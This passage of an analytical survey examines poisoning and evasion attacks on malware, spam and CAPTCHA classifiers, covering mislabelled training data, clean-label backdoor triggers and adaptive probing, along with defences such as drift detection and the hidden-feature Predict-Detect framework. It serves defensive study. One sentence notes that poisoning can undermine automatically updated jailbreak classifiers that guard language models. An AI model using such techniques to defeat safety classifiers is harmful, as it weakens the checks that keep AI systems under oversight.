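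The researchers then trained new classifiers on data that included some of the altered files. They used nine values for the share of altered files in the training data, from 0.1% to 20%, and eleven for the fraction of those files labelled "benign", from none to all. This gave 99 classifiers for each collection. The mislabelled fraction represents how often the independent classifier that assigns the labels also misclassifies the altered files. The researchers tested each classifier on altered files it had not trained on and recorded the share it accepted (the EAR).

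On the family collection, a classifier trained without altered files had an EAR of 26.1%. When mislabelled altered files made up just 0.5% of the training data, the EAR rose to 92.8%. Correctly labelled altered files instead made the classifier better at detecting others like them. Adding altered files still helped at almost every share of the training data tested when a tenth of them were mislabelled, but it hurt at every share when a fifth were.

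On the type collection, the EAR started much higher, at 72.9%. Including altered files still lowered it when a fifth of them had the wrong label, and in some cases when three tenths did. In these experiments, retraining began to harm the defender once an attacker had fooled the labelling system on somewhere between a fifth and two fifths of the samples.

Even that may be difficult if the labels come from good detectors. Most of the ten leading antivirus products that the researchers tested resisted the altered files, and the tools had limited success against a newer classifier trained on EMBER2024, an updated version of the dataset. A pipeline that took its labels from detectors like these might well improve by training on the attacker's files, but one that relied on a weaker detector would be at much greater risk.

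Ordinary testing would probably have missed the damage. The researchers measured general performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of malware detected) and has a maximum of 1. The family classifier scored 0.9960 without altered files, and the classifier whose EAR had risen to 92.8% scored the same. The ordinary test set contained no altered files, so testing on it could not reveal the change. Across all 99 family classifiers, F1 never fell below 0.9890.

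The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The family classifier had apparently overfitted to a narrow range of files, since it detected only 27.5% of the malware in the type collection, while the type classifier detected 87.7% of the malware in the family collection. The researchers had no dates for the files, so they could not test the classifiers on malware newer than the training data. They also did not check that the altered files still worked, and they set the mislabelled fraction themselves. A real labelling system's mistakes would probably concentrate on the files that most resemble legitimate software, which could make the poison stronger or weaker than in the experiment.

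### Human analysts and correct labels

A careful analyst is harder to fool than a filter, but analysts can examine only a small part of the incoming data. Severi and colleagues describe screening shared malware files as very laborious, because there are so many and the work needs specialised staff and tools. If a pipeline sends analysts only the cases that software cannot settle, an attacker can avoid them with samples that the software labels confidently. If analysts do review the attacker's samples, the attacker needs ones that do harm even with the correct label, as the SpamBayes attack messages did.

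Severi and colleagues designed a backdoor attack on malware classifiers that works with correct labels. The attacker adds a particular combination of feature values, called a trigger, to harmless programs. Antivirus engines correctly label these programs as benign, and the next classifier trained on them learns to associate the trigger with benign software. The attacker can then add the same trigger to malware so that the classifier labels it as benign. The classifier behaves normally on programs without the trigger.

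An attacker can build the trigger from the features that most influence the classifier, which the researchers identified using SHAP. In the strongest version of their attack, the attacker had full access to the model and the training data. They added a trigger made of eight of the 2,351 features to 6,000 harmless files, or 1% of the training set. The retrained classifier detected less than 3% of the malware that carried the trigger, while the original classifier had detected all of it. Accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1% on average. A neural network was more resistant. With 1% of the training set poisoned and a 32-feature trigger, it still detected about 5% of the malware that carried the trigger.

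Most real attackers have less access and less freedom. The researchers built a tool that could alter 17 of the features in working Windows programs, and repeated the attack using only those. An attacker who learned feature influence only by querying the classifier, and who again supplied 1% of the training set, reduced detection of marked malware to 44.62%. When feature influence was estimated on a surrogate model instead, detection fell only to 54.53%. The gap of about ten percentage points is direct evidence that probing the target can strengthen a poisoning attack, but it is rough because the method of choosing the trigger may also have differed.

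The attack dates from 2020, and Yudin and colleagues still used it in 2024 as their example of a state-of-the-art poisoning attack with correct labels. They add that attackers may introduce the marked samples in the original training data or during a later retraining, when the pipeline collects them as drifted samples.

### Generated variants of collected attacks

Some pipelines use a generative model to write variations on each attack they collect, so that the classifier can learn to recognise a new kind of attack from a few examples. If an attacker gets a poisoned sample collected and its influence survives the rewriting, the pipeline generates more poisoned samples from it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can use this step to poison automatically updated jailbreak classifiers, which detect attempts to get around a language model's safety rules,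 though the attack relies on injection rather than probing.

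## Why retraining may not restore the classifier

Retraining works well against ordinary concept drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared malware classifiers that never retrained with others that retrained on a schedule or whenever a drift detector raised an alarm. Across 400 experiments, classifiers that retrained after alarms were far more accurate than those that never retrained, and only slightly less accurate than those that retrained on a schedule. Attackers who adapt to the classifier can make retraining fail by getting wrong labels into the training data, which better labelling fixes. They can also send samples that the features cannot tell apart from legitimate ones, and better labelling does not help with those.

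### Wrong labels and overlapping samples

Sethi and colleagues use an example with two features that are each either 0 or 1. The only legitimate training sample is (1,1), the only malicious one is (0,0), and the classifier accepts a sample if either feature is 1. The samples (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) all evade this rule.

If the attacker sends (1,0) and the pipeline pseudo-labels it legitimate, training on that label makes the next model more likely to accept the attack. If an analyst corrects the label, retraining can fit all the data by accepting a sample only if the second feature is 1. Similarly, relying on the first feature stops (0,1), and requiring both features to be 1 stops an attacker who sends both samples. Košťál and Jureček saw the same effect on a larger scale, when altered malware became useful training data once it was correctly labelled.

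Labelling (1,1) correctly does not help the defender. The training data now contain the same point twice, once as legitimate and once as malicious, so any rule gets one of them wrong. Sethi and Kantardzic call this data nullification and credit the idea to the 2013 paper by Kantchelian and colleagues. To recover, the defender needs new features and new training data that include them, which takes time and money. An attacker who picks one of the three evading samples at random chooses (1,1) a third of the time, so the defender can recover by retraining in the other two thirds.

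A sample can match legitimate ones on every measured feature and still be harmful. For example, a fraudulent email might have the same length, headers and vocabulary as a real invoice, and differ only in a bank account number that the filter does not examine. Nullification therefore depends on the features as well as the attack, and some features are much harder to match than others. Yang and colleagues assume that malware authors can increase feature values, by adding calls or padding to a file, but cannot decrease them without breaking the file. Such an attacker cannot match a legitimate program that has a lower value than the malware on any feature.

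### The limit on recovery

With real data, overlap is a matter of degree, and a standard result in statistics gives the lowest error that any classifier could reach. Let $P(x)$ be the share of legitimate samples with feature values $x$, and $Q(x)$ the share of attack samples with those values. If the two classes are equally common, the best rule assigns each $x$ to the class in which it occurs more often. Its error rate is

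$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \min\big(P(x),Q(x)\big)=\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

The total variation distance, TV, is 1 when the classes do not overlap and 0 when they are identical, in which case the best classifier does no better than a coin toss. The limit can be high even when the classes differ. If a filter used only one yes-or-no feature, present in 90% of legitimate messages and 70% of attacks, the distance would be 0.2 and the error at least 40%. Neither more training data nor a better algorithm can bring the error below the limit. Adding a feature never reduces the distance and may increase it, which would lower the limit.

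Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the attack samples is distributed exactly like the legitimate data and that the rest is perfectly separable. The sum above then equals $q$, so the error is at least $q/2$. If the rest also overlaps, the error is higher. With $q = 0.2$, the best classifier misclassifies 10% of samples, because it accepts a fifth of the attacks. Rejecting any share of those accepted attacks would mean rejecting the same share of legitimate samples, so a filter that stopped half of them would also block half the legitimate mail.

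When attacks are rare, the overall error can be low even if the classifier misses many of them. If attacks make up 10% of the traffic and $q$ is still 0.2, the minimum error is only 2%, but the classifier misses a fifth of the attacks, as before.

### What an accepted probe reveals

The defender's choice of classifier affects how much overlap an attack creates. Sethi and colleagues compared several designs using an example with any number of binary features, in which the legitimate sample is 1 on every feature and the malicious one is 0 on every feature. The attacker probes at random. The evasion probability is the chance that the classifier accepts a probe. The adversarial certainty is the chance that an accepted probe is a copy of the legitimate sample. With ten features there are 1,024 possible probes, which gives these values:

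| Design | Accepts a sample if | Evasion probability | Adversarial certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | one particular feature is 1 | 1/2 | 1/512 |
| One-class model of legitimate data | all ten features are 1 | 1/1,024 | 1 |
| One-class model of malicious data | at least one feature is 1 | 1,023/1,024 | 1/1,023 |
| Majority vote | at least six features are 1 | 386/1,024 | 1/386 |
| Randomised model | all five features in a randomly chosen set are 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 |

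The paper gives the majority vote the same values as the simple model, 1/2 and 1/512. That is wrong for ten features, because 252 of the 1,024 probes have exactly five features set to 1, which is not a majority.

In every row, the evasion probability times the adversarial certainty is 1/1,024, because this product is the chance that a random probe copies the legitimate sample, which every design accepts. For blind probing, the design therefore affects what the attacker learns from an accepted probe, but not how often they hit a nullifying sample. An attacker who gets past the one-class model of legitimate data has found a copy and can send it as often as they like. Against the simple model, the copy is one of 512 accepted samples, and the attacker cannot tell from the classifier's answers which one it is.

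The comparison changes if the attacker chooses each probe based on earlier answers. Against the majority vote, they can adjust an accepted sample until changing a single feature would change the decision, then vary the other features one at a time to see which value of each counts towards acceptance. About 20 probes are enough to reconstruct the whole legitimate sample. The one-class model rejects every sample except the legitimate one, so a rejection doesn't show which features are correct, and the attacker may have to try most of the 1,024 possibilities. Probing the simple model reveals nothing about the nine features it doesn't use. An adaptive attacker therefore learns the most from the majority vote, which looked almost as safe as the simple model in the table.

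### Adversarial margin density

Most real features take too many values for exact copies to be common, so Sethi and colleagues measure the attacker's remaining uncertainty indirectly. Adversarial margin density (AMD) is the share of successful attack samples on which an ensemble trained on different feature subsets disagrees strongly. The ensemble consists of 50 linear SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features in the original training data. Let $A$ be the set of attack samples that the deployed classifier accepted, and let $p_L(x)$ and $p_M(x)$ be the shares of the 50 models that vote "legitimate" and "malicious" on sample $x$. Then

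$$\mathrm{AMD}=\frac{\big|\{x\in A:\ |p_L(x)-p_M(x)|\le\theta\}\big|}{|A|},$$

where the researchers set $\theta$ to 0.5. Samples that meet the condition are inside the margin. A vote of 30 to 20 gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.2, so the sample is inside. A vote of 45 to 5 gives a gap of 0.8, so the sample is outside. The change comes between 37 to 13 and 38 to 12.

A high AMD means that many attack samples resemble legitimate ones on some features but not others, so the defender may be able to separate them using the features that differ. A low AMD suggests that the attacker has matched most features at once.

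However, a low AMD does not prove that the samples overlap with legitimate data. The formula ignores the direction of the vote, so a sample that 45 of the 50 models classify as malicious also counts as outside the margin, although it would be easy to block. Even a unanimous vote for "legitimate" shows only which side of the boundary a sample is on. In the researchers' synthetic dataset, legitimate values cluster around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and malicious values cluster around 0.25. All 50 models would probably classify a sample with the value 1 on every feature as legitimate, but it is five standard deviations from the legitimate average on each feature, so a retrained classifier could learn to reject it.

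### Are restrictive classifiers harder to repair?

A one-class classifier trained on legitimate data draws a tight boundary around its training samples and rejects everything else. Many security researchers favour such restrictive designs because they are hard to evade. Sethi and colleagues argue that these designs are a poor long-term choice because it is hard to recover from attacks that succeed.

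To test this, they ran the Anchor Points attack against a one-class SVM and against an ordinary linear classifier trained on both classes. They also measured "data leakage", which is meant to show how close the attack samples come to the legitimate training data. To do this, they trained a separate one-class classifier on the legitimate samples and counted the attack samples it accepted. The last column below is the product of the EAR and the leakage.

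| Dataset | Defender's model | EAR | Data leakage | AMD | EAR × leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 features | One-class | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Synthetic, 2 features | Two-class | 0.89 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Synthetic, 10 features | One-class | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Synthetic, 10 features | Two-class | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| CAPTCHA | One-class | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.20 |
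| CAPTCHA | Two-class | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The one-class model had a lower EAR, higher leakage and an AMD of 0 on all three datasets. The researchers conclude that it makes attacks harder but leaves the defender helpless once one begins.

That conclusion is too general. Retraining is affected by how many nullifying samples get in, which depends on the EAR as well as the leakage. If the leakage is a share of successful attacks, the last column gives the share of all attack samples that both pass the defender and lie close to legitimate data. On the synthetic data with ten features, that share is about 3% for the one-class model and 10% for the two-class model, so the more restrictive one-class model does better. On the CAPTCHA data, the one-class model does much worse, with 20% against 1%.

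The paper does not make clear whether the leakage is a share of successful attacks or of all attack samples, but in each comparison the same model leaks less under either reading. If it is a share of all attack samples, the one-class model on ten features lets in nullifying samples at a rate of at most 4%, because its EAR is 4%, while the two-class model's rate is at least 9%. On the CAPTCHA data, the one-class rate is at least 11% and the two-class rate is at most 1%.

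The leakage figures are hard to reconcile with the settings the paper lists. In its two-feature illustration, the classifier that measures leakage has the same settings as the one-class defender. If the two were also identical in the experiments, the one-class defender's leakage would equal the EAR if measured as a share of all attacks, or 1 if measured as a share of successful attacks. The reported values match neither, so the two models probably differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

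The experiment covers only three datasets, two of them synthetic. The researchers left out the others because the one-class classifier was not accurate enough on them, which is an argument against the design. Even on the three they used, its accuracy on the training data was between 96.4% and 97.6%, compared with 100% for the two-class model. The results support the narrower claim that successful attacks on a restrictive model tend to be harder to separate from legitimate data. Whether more of these attacks get through depends on how well the model blocks attacks.

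### Ensembles and the high-confidence attack

Another common way to make a classifier robust is to combine many models trained on different features, so that changing a few features does not change the classification. An attacker who wants to disguise a particular malicious sample then has to alter more features. Sethi and colleagues point out that combining models does much less against an attacker who will use any sample that gets through. In their tests on five datasets, the EARs for an ensemble of 50 linear SVMs and a single linear SVM differed by only 0.01 on average.

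The ensemble also gives a patient attacker information about many features. When the attacker kept only high-confidence samples, on which at least 45 of the 50 surrogate models agreed, the AMD fell on every dataset:

| Dataset | AMD, ordinary Anchor Points | AMD, high-confidence variant |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (10 features) | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| CAPTCHA | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Phishing (web pages) | 0.62 | 0.19 |
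| Handwritten digits 0 and 8 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Handwritten digits 1 and 7 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

On the phishing data, 62 of every 100 successful attack samples were inside the margin before filtering and 19 afterwards. (The researchers also tested an ensemble that randomised its answers, but an attacker who repeated each query overcame most of that protection.)

Some of the fall comes from the test's design. The attacker's filter and the AMD use the same kind of ensemble. The filter keeps samples with a vote gap of at least 0.8, and the AMD counts samples with a gap of at most 0.5, so the attacker was selecting for almost exactly what the AMD measures. The experiment does show that an attacker who never saw the training data can build a filter whose votes closely match those of the defender's ensemble, but not that the remaining samples overlap with legitimate ones.

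### How much retraining recovered

In a related experiment, Sethi and Kantardzic retrained classifiers after attacks filtered in the same way. They simulated streams of 20,000 samples, half of them legitimate, with the main attack beginning halfway through. A classifier that was never retrained was between 68.9% and 74.3% accurate over the whole stream. A classifier that missed every sample in the main attack but got everything else right would score 75%.

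A version that received the correct label for every sample, and retrained when its error rate rose, reached between 93.8% and 97.7% accuracy. If nullification had been complete, no classifier could have exceeded 75% overall. The results also limit how much partial nullification can have occurred. Accuracy was lowest on the phishing data, where errors made up 6.2% of the stream, or 12.4% of the second half if they all fell there. By the $q/2$ rule, at most about a quarter of the attack samples can have been distributed like legitimate ones. The true share was probably much lower, since some of the errors were ordinary mistakes. On the CAPTCHA data, where the AMD under this kind of attack had fallen to 0.002, the same calculation gives at most about 9%.

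In a longer test, the attacker probed and attacked the updated model in each of five cycles, yet accuracy with full labels averaged between 94.8% and 97.6%. A low AMD is therefore weak evidence of nullification. But the defender in these tests had every label immediately, which the researchers call unrealistic.

Retraining recovered less in *NetGuise* (2026), a study of software that disguises network traffic to get it past a censor's classifier. In each round, the researchers trained a new classifier with the same features on data that included disguised traffic from earlier rounds. On the paper's measure of evasion success, the censor recovered 19.6% in the first round, then 10.4%, 5.6% and 3.3%. To block the remaining disguises, the censor would have had to tighten the classifier's boundary enough to risk blocking permitted traffic. This diminishing recovery is consistent with being near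 the overlap limit, but it could also mean that the software found new disguises faster than the classifier learned them. The figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

Results for malware detectors are more encouraging. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested detectors over three years and found that retraining on both ordinary samples and samples altered to evade detection kept the success rate of the strongest attack at 0.6%, compared with 99.9% against a detector that did not adapt. The retrained detectors performed almost as well on ordinary samples as a method designed only for ordinary drift. But the attacks followed fixed policies learned in the original training period, so the result doesn't show that the detectors would resist an attacker who adapts after each retraining.

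### Why drift detectors miss these attacks

Some pipelines retrain only when a drift detector raises an alarm, so an attack that the detector misses may never lead to retraining. Many detectors track the classifier's error rate, which requires correct labels for recent samples. Because labels are expensive, other detectors do without them and measure how much recent data differs from older data. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* shows that commonly used detection schemes can miss drift in streams constructed to evade them.

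When nullification is perfect, a detector without labels has almost nothing to find. The attack samples have exactly the same distribution as legitimate ones, so the stream appears to contain more legitimate traffic and less malicious traffic. The defender might notice that the usual attacks have disappeared, but the attacker can keep sending some of them, and other attackers probably will anyway. A detector that tracks the error rate could still raise an alarm, but only if somebody labels the new samples correctly.

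Attacks that fall short of nullification can also escape detection if they avoid what the detector measures. In the same simulated streams, Sethi and Kantardzic tested an earlier detector of their own, which raises an alarm when more samples fall inside an ensemble's margin. It works when only a few informative features change, because the ensemble's models then start to disagree. The filtered attacks changed many features together and stayed outside the margin, so the detector raised no alarm on any of the four datasets. The classifier therefore did not retrain and was no more accurate than one with no detector. In the five-cycle streams, the detector caught two of the five attacks on the phishing and digits data and none on the other two datasets.

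The choice of measure strongly affects which samples a detector flags. Yang and colleagues compared two malware detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE compresses each sample into a few numbers and flags it if it is unusually far from the centre of every known class. Transcendent can use the distance from a decision boundary, so it may treat a sample far inside the benign region as typical of benign software. In the experiments, larger changes to malware usually made it more likely to fool the classifier, but they could also move it so far from the benign centre that CADE flagged it. Transcendent was more likely to miss such samples when it used the same compressed representation. Neither measure would flag a sample that truly resembles legitimate software, because it is close to the benign centre.

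Imperfect attackers face a trade-off between evading the classifier and avoiding the detector. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) gave an attacker full access to a malware classifier and varied how far each feature could change. With small changes, only 3.1% of the altered malware evaded the classifier, which may be little more than the classifier's ordinary error rate. With the largest changes in that test, 72% evaded it, but an index of the shift in the classifier's scores rose from 0.10 to 0.51. When the attacker also tried to keep the altered features close to the originals, 53% still evaded it and the index was 0.38.

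These results probably make detection look easier than it is. The index compared scores for altered malware with scores for unaltered malware, while a monitor in a real pipeline receives attacks mixed with legitimate traffic, with no labels to separate them. The attacker also tried to keep the samples similar to other malware rather than to legitimate software, so the test did not cover the kind of attack that leads to nullification.

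Making a drift detector more sensitive exposes it to a different attack. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes poisoning that imitates the arrival of a new kind of data. This false drift can make the classifier adapt wrongly, or prevent it from adapting to a real change that happens at the same time. The attack is especially harmful when labels are scarce, because the few available may go to the attacker's samples.

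## Keeping informative features out of the deployed model

The filtered attacks evaded drift detection because they matched many features at once. The attacker could learn to match those features because the deployed ensemble used all of them. Sethi and colleagues suggest leaving some informative features out of the deployed model and reserving them for detection and retraining. The existence of these features does not have to be secret, because an attacker who knows that the system records them may still not know how well they separate malicious from legitimate samples.

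### Why probing misses an unused feature

Let $e$ be a sample's values on the exposed features, which the deployed model uses, and $h$ its values on the hidden ones. The deployed classifier computes

$$f(e,h)=g(e),$$

so changing $h$ never changes the answer. This is true however many probes the attacker sends and however detailed the answers are. Even exact scores would only show, correctly, that the hidden features have no influence on this model. They would not show whether another model could use those features to separate the classes.

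In the earlier example with ten binary features, the legitimate sample is 1 on every feature. If the defender deploys a majority vote of only five features, an adaptive attacker can still work out the legitimate values of those five. But if they guess the five hidden features at random, they copy the whole legitimate sample only once in 32 tries on average. The other attempts are wrong on at least one hidden feature, so a later model can separate them from the legitimate sample.

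A ready-made majority vote over the five hidden features would do much worse, because half of all guesses get at least three of the five right. The defender does better by collecting and labelling some attacks, then training a stricter rule, such as one that requires all five hidden features to be 1. Real legitimate samples vary too much for a rule that strict, but hidden features are probably still more useful for retraining than as a second filter.

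### Removing half the features at random

Sethi and colleagues tested the idea on the same five datasets as before. They removed a random half of the features, trained an ensemble of 50 linear SVMs on the rest, and attacked it with the high-confidence variant of Anchor Points. They also trained a model on the removed features and measured how many of the attack samples it accepted.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, half the features | AMD, all features | AMD, half the features | Attacks accepted by the hidden-feature model |
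|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (10 features) | 100% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.172 | 67% |
| CAPTCHA | 100% | 100% | 0.002 | 0.075 | 65% |
| Phishing | 93.1% | 89.4% | 0.19 | 0.562 | 47% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 0.22 | 0.648 | 32% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 0.16 | 0.517 | 32% |

Hiding features did not prevent evasion, since the deployed model's EAR was 99% on every dataset. But AMD, the share of successful attacks on which an ensemble trained on different feature subsets disagrees strongly, rose by 0.28 on average. The model trained on the hidden features accepted 32% to 67% of the attacks, roughly what one would expect if the attacker guessed the hidden values.

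AMD was only 0.075 on the CAPTCHA data, so more than 92% of the successful attacks there were outside the margin. Yet the hidden-feature model rejected 35% of the CAPTCHA attacks. This is probably because each model in the AMD ensemble mixes exposed and hidden features, so the exposed features the attacker has matched can outweigh the hidden ones. A defender would probably get a clearer signal by comparing a model that uses only exposed features with one that uses only hidden features.

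The researchers call the loss of accuracy marginal because it was under five percentage points on every dataset. But errors rose from 6.9% to 10.6% on the phishing data and about tenfold, from 0.5% to 5.1%, on the digits 1 and 7. For a spam filter, an increase like the one on the digits would mean one mistake in 20 messages instead of one in 200. These figures are for accuracy on the training data, so the loss on new data could differ.

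A smaller feature set can also make evasion easier. Suppose a linear filter gives 20 suspicious words equal weight, and a spammer whose message contains them all has to remove ten to get it delivered. If the filter uses only ten of the words and lowers its threshold in proportion, removing five is enough. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* that this can happen even when ordinary accuracy stays the same. They therefore select features using a weighted sum of accuracy and the average number of changes an attacker needs. A defender could use the same criterion to decide which features to expose.

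The hidden-feature experiment could not show this drawback, because its attacker would use any sample that got through and the EAR was already close to 100% with all the features in use.

### The Predict-Detect framework

Sethi and Kantardzic developed the idea into Predict-Detect, a framework for classifying a continuous stream of samples. The defender first splits the features between two models. If the system has natural parts, such as a face recogniser and a fingerprint scanner, the split can follow them. Otherwise, the framework ranks the features by the gap between the class averages relative to the spread within each class. It then assigns them alternately to the two models, because a random split might give one model most of the informative features.

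Ranking seems to keep the loss of accuracy small on most security data. The researchers split the features of five datasets this way and used cross-validation, which tests each model on samples left out of its training. The less accurate half of the features scored 95.9% on one spam collection and 96.7% on another, compared with 96.2% and 97.5% for all the features. On network intrusion data, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 97.1%. It fell most on the phishing data, from 96.3% to 92.1%, which more than doubled the errors.

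After the split, the defender deploys one model, called the prediction model, and users and attackers receive only its verdicts. The detection model classifies the same samples in private. Its verdicts must not affect how the defender treats individual samples. If the defender used them to block messages, an attacker could learn about the hidden features by testing which messages get blocked.

The framework then monitors how often the two models disagree. Let $d_t$ be 1 if they disagree on sample $t$ and 0 if they agree. The framework updates a running average,

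$$D_t=\lambda D_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)d_t,\qquad \lambda=\frac{N-1}{N},$$

where $N$ is 500 in the main experiments. Cross-validation on the training data gives the normal level of disagreement and its standard deviation. The framework raises an alarm when the running average is more than three standard deviations from normal.

For example, suppose attacks are half of the traffic and the detection model rejects 35% of them, as the hidden-feature model did on the CAPTCHA data. If the prediction model accepts them all, disagreement rises by 17.5 percentage points. With a standard deviation of one point, the average crosses the threshold after about 94 samples. If attacks are only 5% of the traffic, disagreement rises by 1.75 points, which is too little to trigger an alarm. Halving the threshold would allow an alarm after about 970 samples but would also make false alarms more likely.

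After an alarm, the framework collects the next 500 samples and asks an expert to label them before deciding whether to retrain. If the prediction model's accuracy on them has not fallen significantly, the framework treats the alarm as false and discards the labels. If accuracy has fallen significantly, it retrains both models on the labelled samples. The defender can keep the old split, so that the same features stay hidden, or rank the features again and create a new split.

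### Recovery, delay and labelling cost

Sethi and Kantardzic tested both options on the simulated streams described earlier, in which the main attack starts halfway through. The table gives accuracy over the whole stream and the share of samples that needed labels.

| Dataset | Never retrained | Full labels | Predict-Detect, old split | Predict-Detect, new split | Labels needed, old / new split |
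|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 74.2% | 95.7% | 85.4% | 93.7% | 5% / 2.5% |
| CAPTCHA | 74.3% | 97.7% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 2.5% / 2.5% |
| Phishing | 68.9% | 93.8% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 4.2% / 2.5% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 71.9% | 95.6% | 91.8% | 92.9% | 2.5% / 2.5% |

Both versions detected the attack on every dataset. On the CAPTCHA data they recovered almost as well as a classifier with a correct label for every sample, but on the synthetic data the version that kept the old split recovered only about half as much accuracy as full labelling. This may be because the attacker had already matched most of the exposed features, so retraining on those features alone gave the new model little information for telling malicious samples from legitimate ones.

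The paper does not report accuracy after recovery separately, but its figures set a lower limit. Even if every error occurred after the attack began, accuracy in the second half of the stream would be 93% on the CAPTCHA data and 83% on the phishing data with a new split. These limits include the period before retraining, when the old model missed nearly every attack.

The paper calls the detection delay minimal but gives no figure, though the CAPTCHA results allow a rough estimate. With the old split, the system made about 520 errors in 20,000 samples. Until it retrained, roughly half of the incoming samples were attacks it missed, so it must have retrained within about 1,050 samples of the start of the attack. Collecting samples to label took 500 of those, so the alarm came within about 550 samples on average. The simulation supplied the labels immediately, and human analysts would add to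 the delay.

Each alarm requires 500 labels, or 2.5% of the stream, so the 5% on the synthetic data corresponds to one real alarm and one false one. The phishing figure corresponds to about 0.7 false alarms per run. There were no false alarms with a new split. In longer streams with five attacks each, the new-split version raised five alarms on every dataset, while the old-split version raised between five and seven. Accuracy in these streams averaged 1.9 percentage points below full labelling with new splits and 3.6 points below with old ones.

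The researchers also tried hiding fewer features. On the synthetic data with the old split, accuracy was 96% when they hid 10% of the features and 88% when they hid half. But with so few hidden features, the phishing stream produced two alarms instead of one, and the digits stream three. They recommend hiding between 25% and 50%. The same settings gave 88% in this test and 85.4% in the main experiment, so differences of two or three points between designs may be noise.

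All of this evidence comes from one research group, and no one else appears to have published a test of feature-importance hiding or Predict-Detect. Sethi's doctoral dissertation, *Dynamic adversarial mining* (2017), presents a similar framework, but it is not an independent check because he is the lead author of both papers.

### Choosing which samples to label

When attacks are rare, most of the 500 samples collected after an alarm are legitimate, so labelling a few at random may find hardly any attacks. The two models' disagreements also help to find attacks, so Sethi and Kantardzic took up to half of the labels from samples on which the models disagreed and the rest from samples on which they agreed.

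Tests of this method used synthetic data with new splits and a lower alarm threshold of 1.5 standard deviations. In one test, attacks were 5% of the stream and the expert labelled only 25 of the 500 samples. Random selection found about one attack, and the F1 score over the stream was 0.66. Choosing by disagreement found about 12, and the F1 score rose to 0.84. When half the stream was malicious and the expert labelled 50 samples, random selection had a slightly higher F1 score, 0.92 compared with 0.89.

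Choosing samples by disagreement could also protect against poisoning, because a person would label the attacks that the deployed model would have pseudo-labelled as legitimate. The paper did not test this. It assumes an expert who never makes mistakes, and it leaves attacks on retraining and labelling to future research.

### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows how it works. A defence that relies on hiding something about its features seems to break this rule. Sethi and colleagues reply that the attacker still knows every feature and is only misled about which ones matter. This reply isn't fully convincing, because the defence still depends on the attacker not knowing which features matter.

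A better reply might be to treat the split as a key, which the defender can keep secret under the principle. However, assigning ranked features alternately to the two sides makes a poor key, because an attacker with similar data could repeat the ranking and work out the split. The defender could instead toss a coin for each neighbouring pair of ranked features to decide which feature goes to which side. For the 46 features of the phishing data, that would give $2^{23}$, or about 8 million, possible splits.

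Even a random split is unlikely to stay secret for long. An attacker can learn by probing that the deployed model ignores a feature, though not how informative that feature is. A spammer who finds that a filter ignores links, for example, has good reason to suspect that the defender is using them elsewhere. The attacker could confirm the suspicion by training a surrogate model on public data to see which of the ignored features are informative. The attacker then knows which extra features to match, but still has to find out what values they take in legitimate samples.

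### Copying a legitimate sample

The easiest way to find legitimate feature values is to start from a real sample. A spammer can take a newsletter from their own inbox and replace one link. Every feature, exposed or hidden, that does not depend on the link keeps its legitimate value, so the spammer doesn't need to know that the defender hid any.

The experiments do not cover this attack because they assume that the attacker lacks the defender's training data. Anchor Points can find its first accepted sample by guessing, so that sample need not have realistic values on the hidden features. If it started from a real message instead, its probes would begin with legitimate values on all of these features, and much of the rise in AMD might disappear.

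If none of the features reflect the link that the attacker replaced, data nullification occurs, and neither splitting the features differently nor retraining can undo it. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of research on adversarial machine learning, recommends features that are both informative and hard to manipulate. An attack sample usually has to do something that legitimate samples do not, such as run harmful code or lead the reader to a fraudulent site, so the defender should reserve features that depend on this harmful behaviour.

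Features that the attacker cannot observe or control are also good candidates for keeping out of the deployed model. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) says that security companies often combine known features with undisclosed ones, such as a program's reputation score, which a malware detector might not disclose. It distinguishes the features an attacker knows from those an attacker can modify. Hiding a feature's importance affects only what the attacker knows. A reputation that takes months of honest behaviour to build would be useful even if everyone knew that the detector relied on it.

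### Features that change together

Hidden features also lose their value if an attacker accidentally changes them while changing the exposed ones. A spammer who pads a message with ordinary text to alter its word frequencies also alters its length. Suciu and colleagues warn that secrecy does not prevent such indirect changes, and give the example of an attacker who posts tweets to change the frequency of certain words, which also changes any feature that counts tweets.

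Sethi and Kantardzic describe their two feature sets as orthogonal, but they show only that each set classifies accurately without the other. An attacker might still be unable to change one set without changing the other. Their simulated attacks don't test this, because Anchor Points can set each feature directly, whereas a real attacker edits a message or a program, and each edit may change several features.

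These side effects do not always help the attacker. Padding might make a message's vocabulary look legitimate but its length unusual, which a hidden length feature would detect. The outcome depends on the application, so a defender would need to test it with edits to real samples. The paper suggests grouping correlated features before splitting them. If each group stays on one side of the split, edits to the exposed features should disturb the hidden ones less.

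### Deploying a hidden feature uses it up

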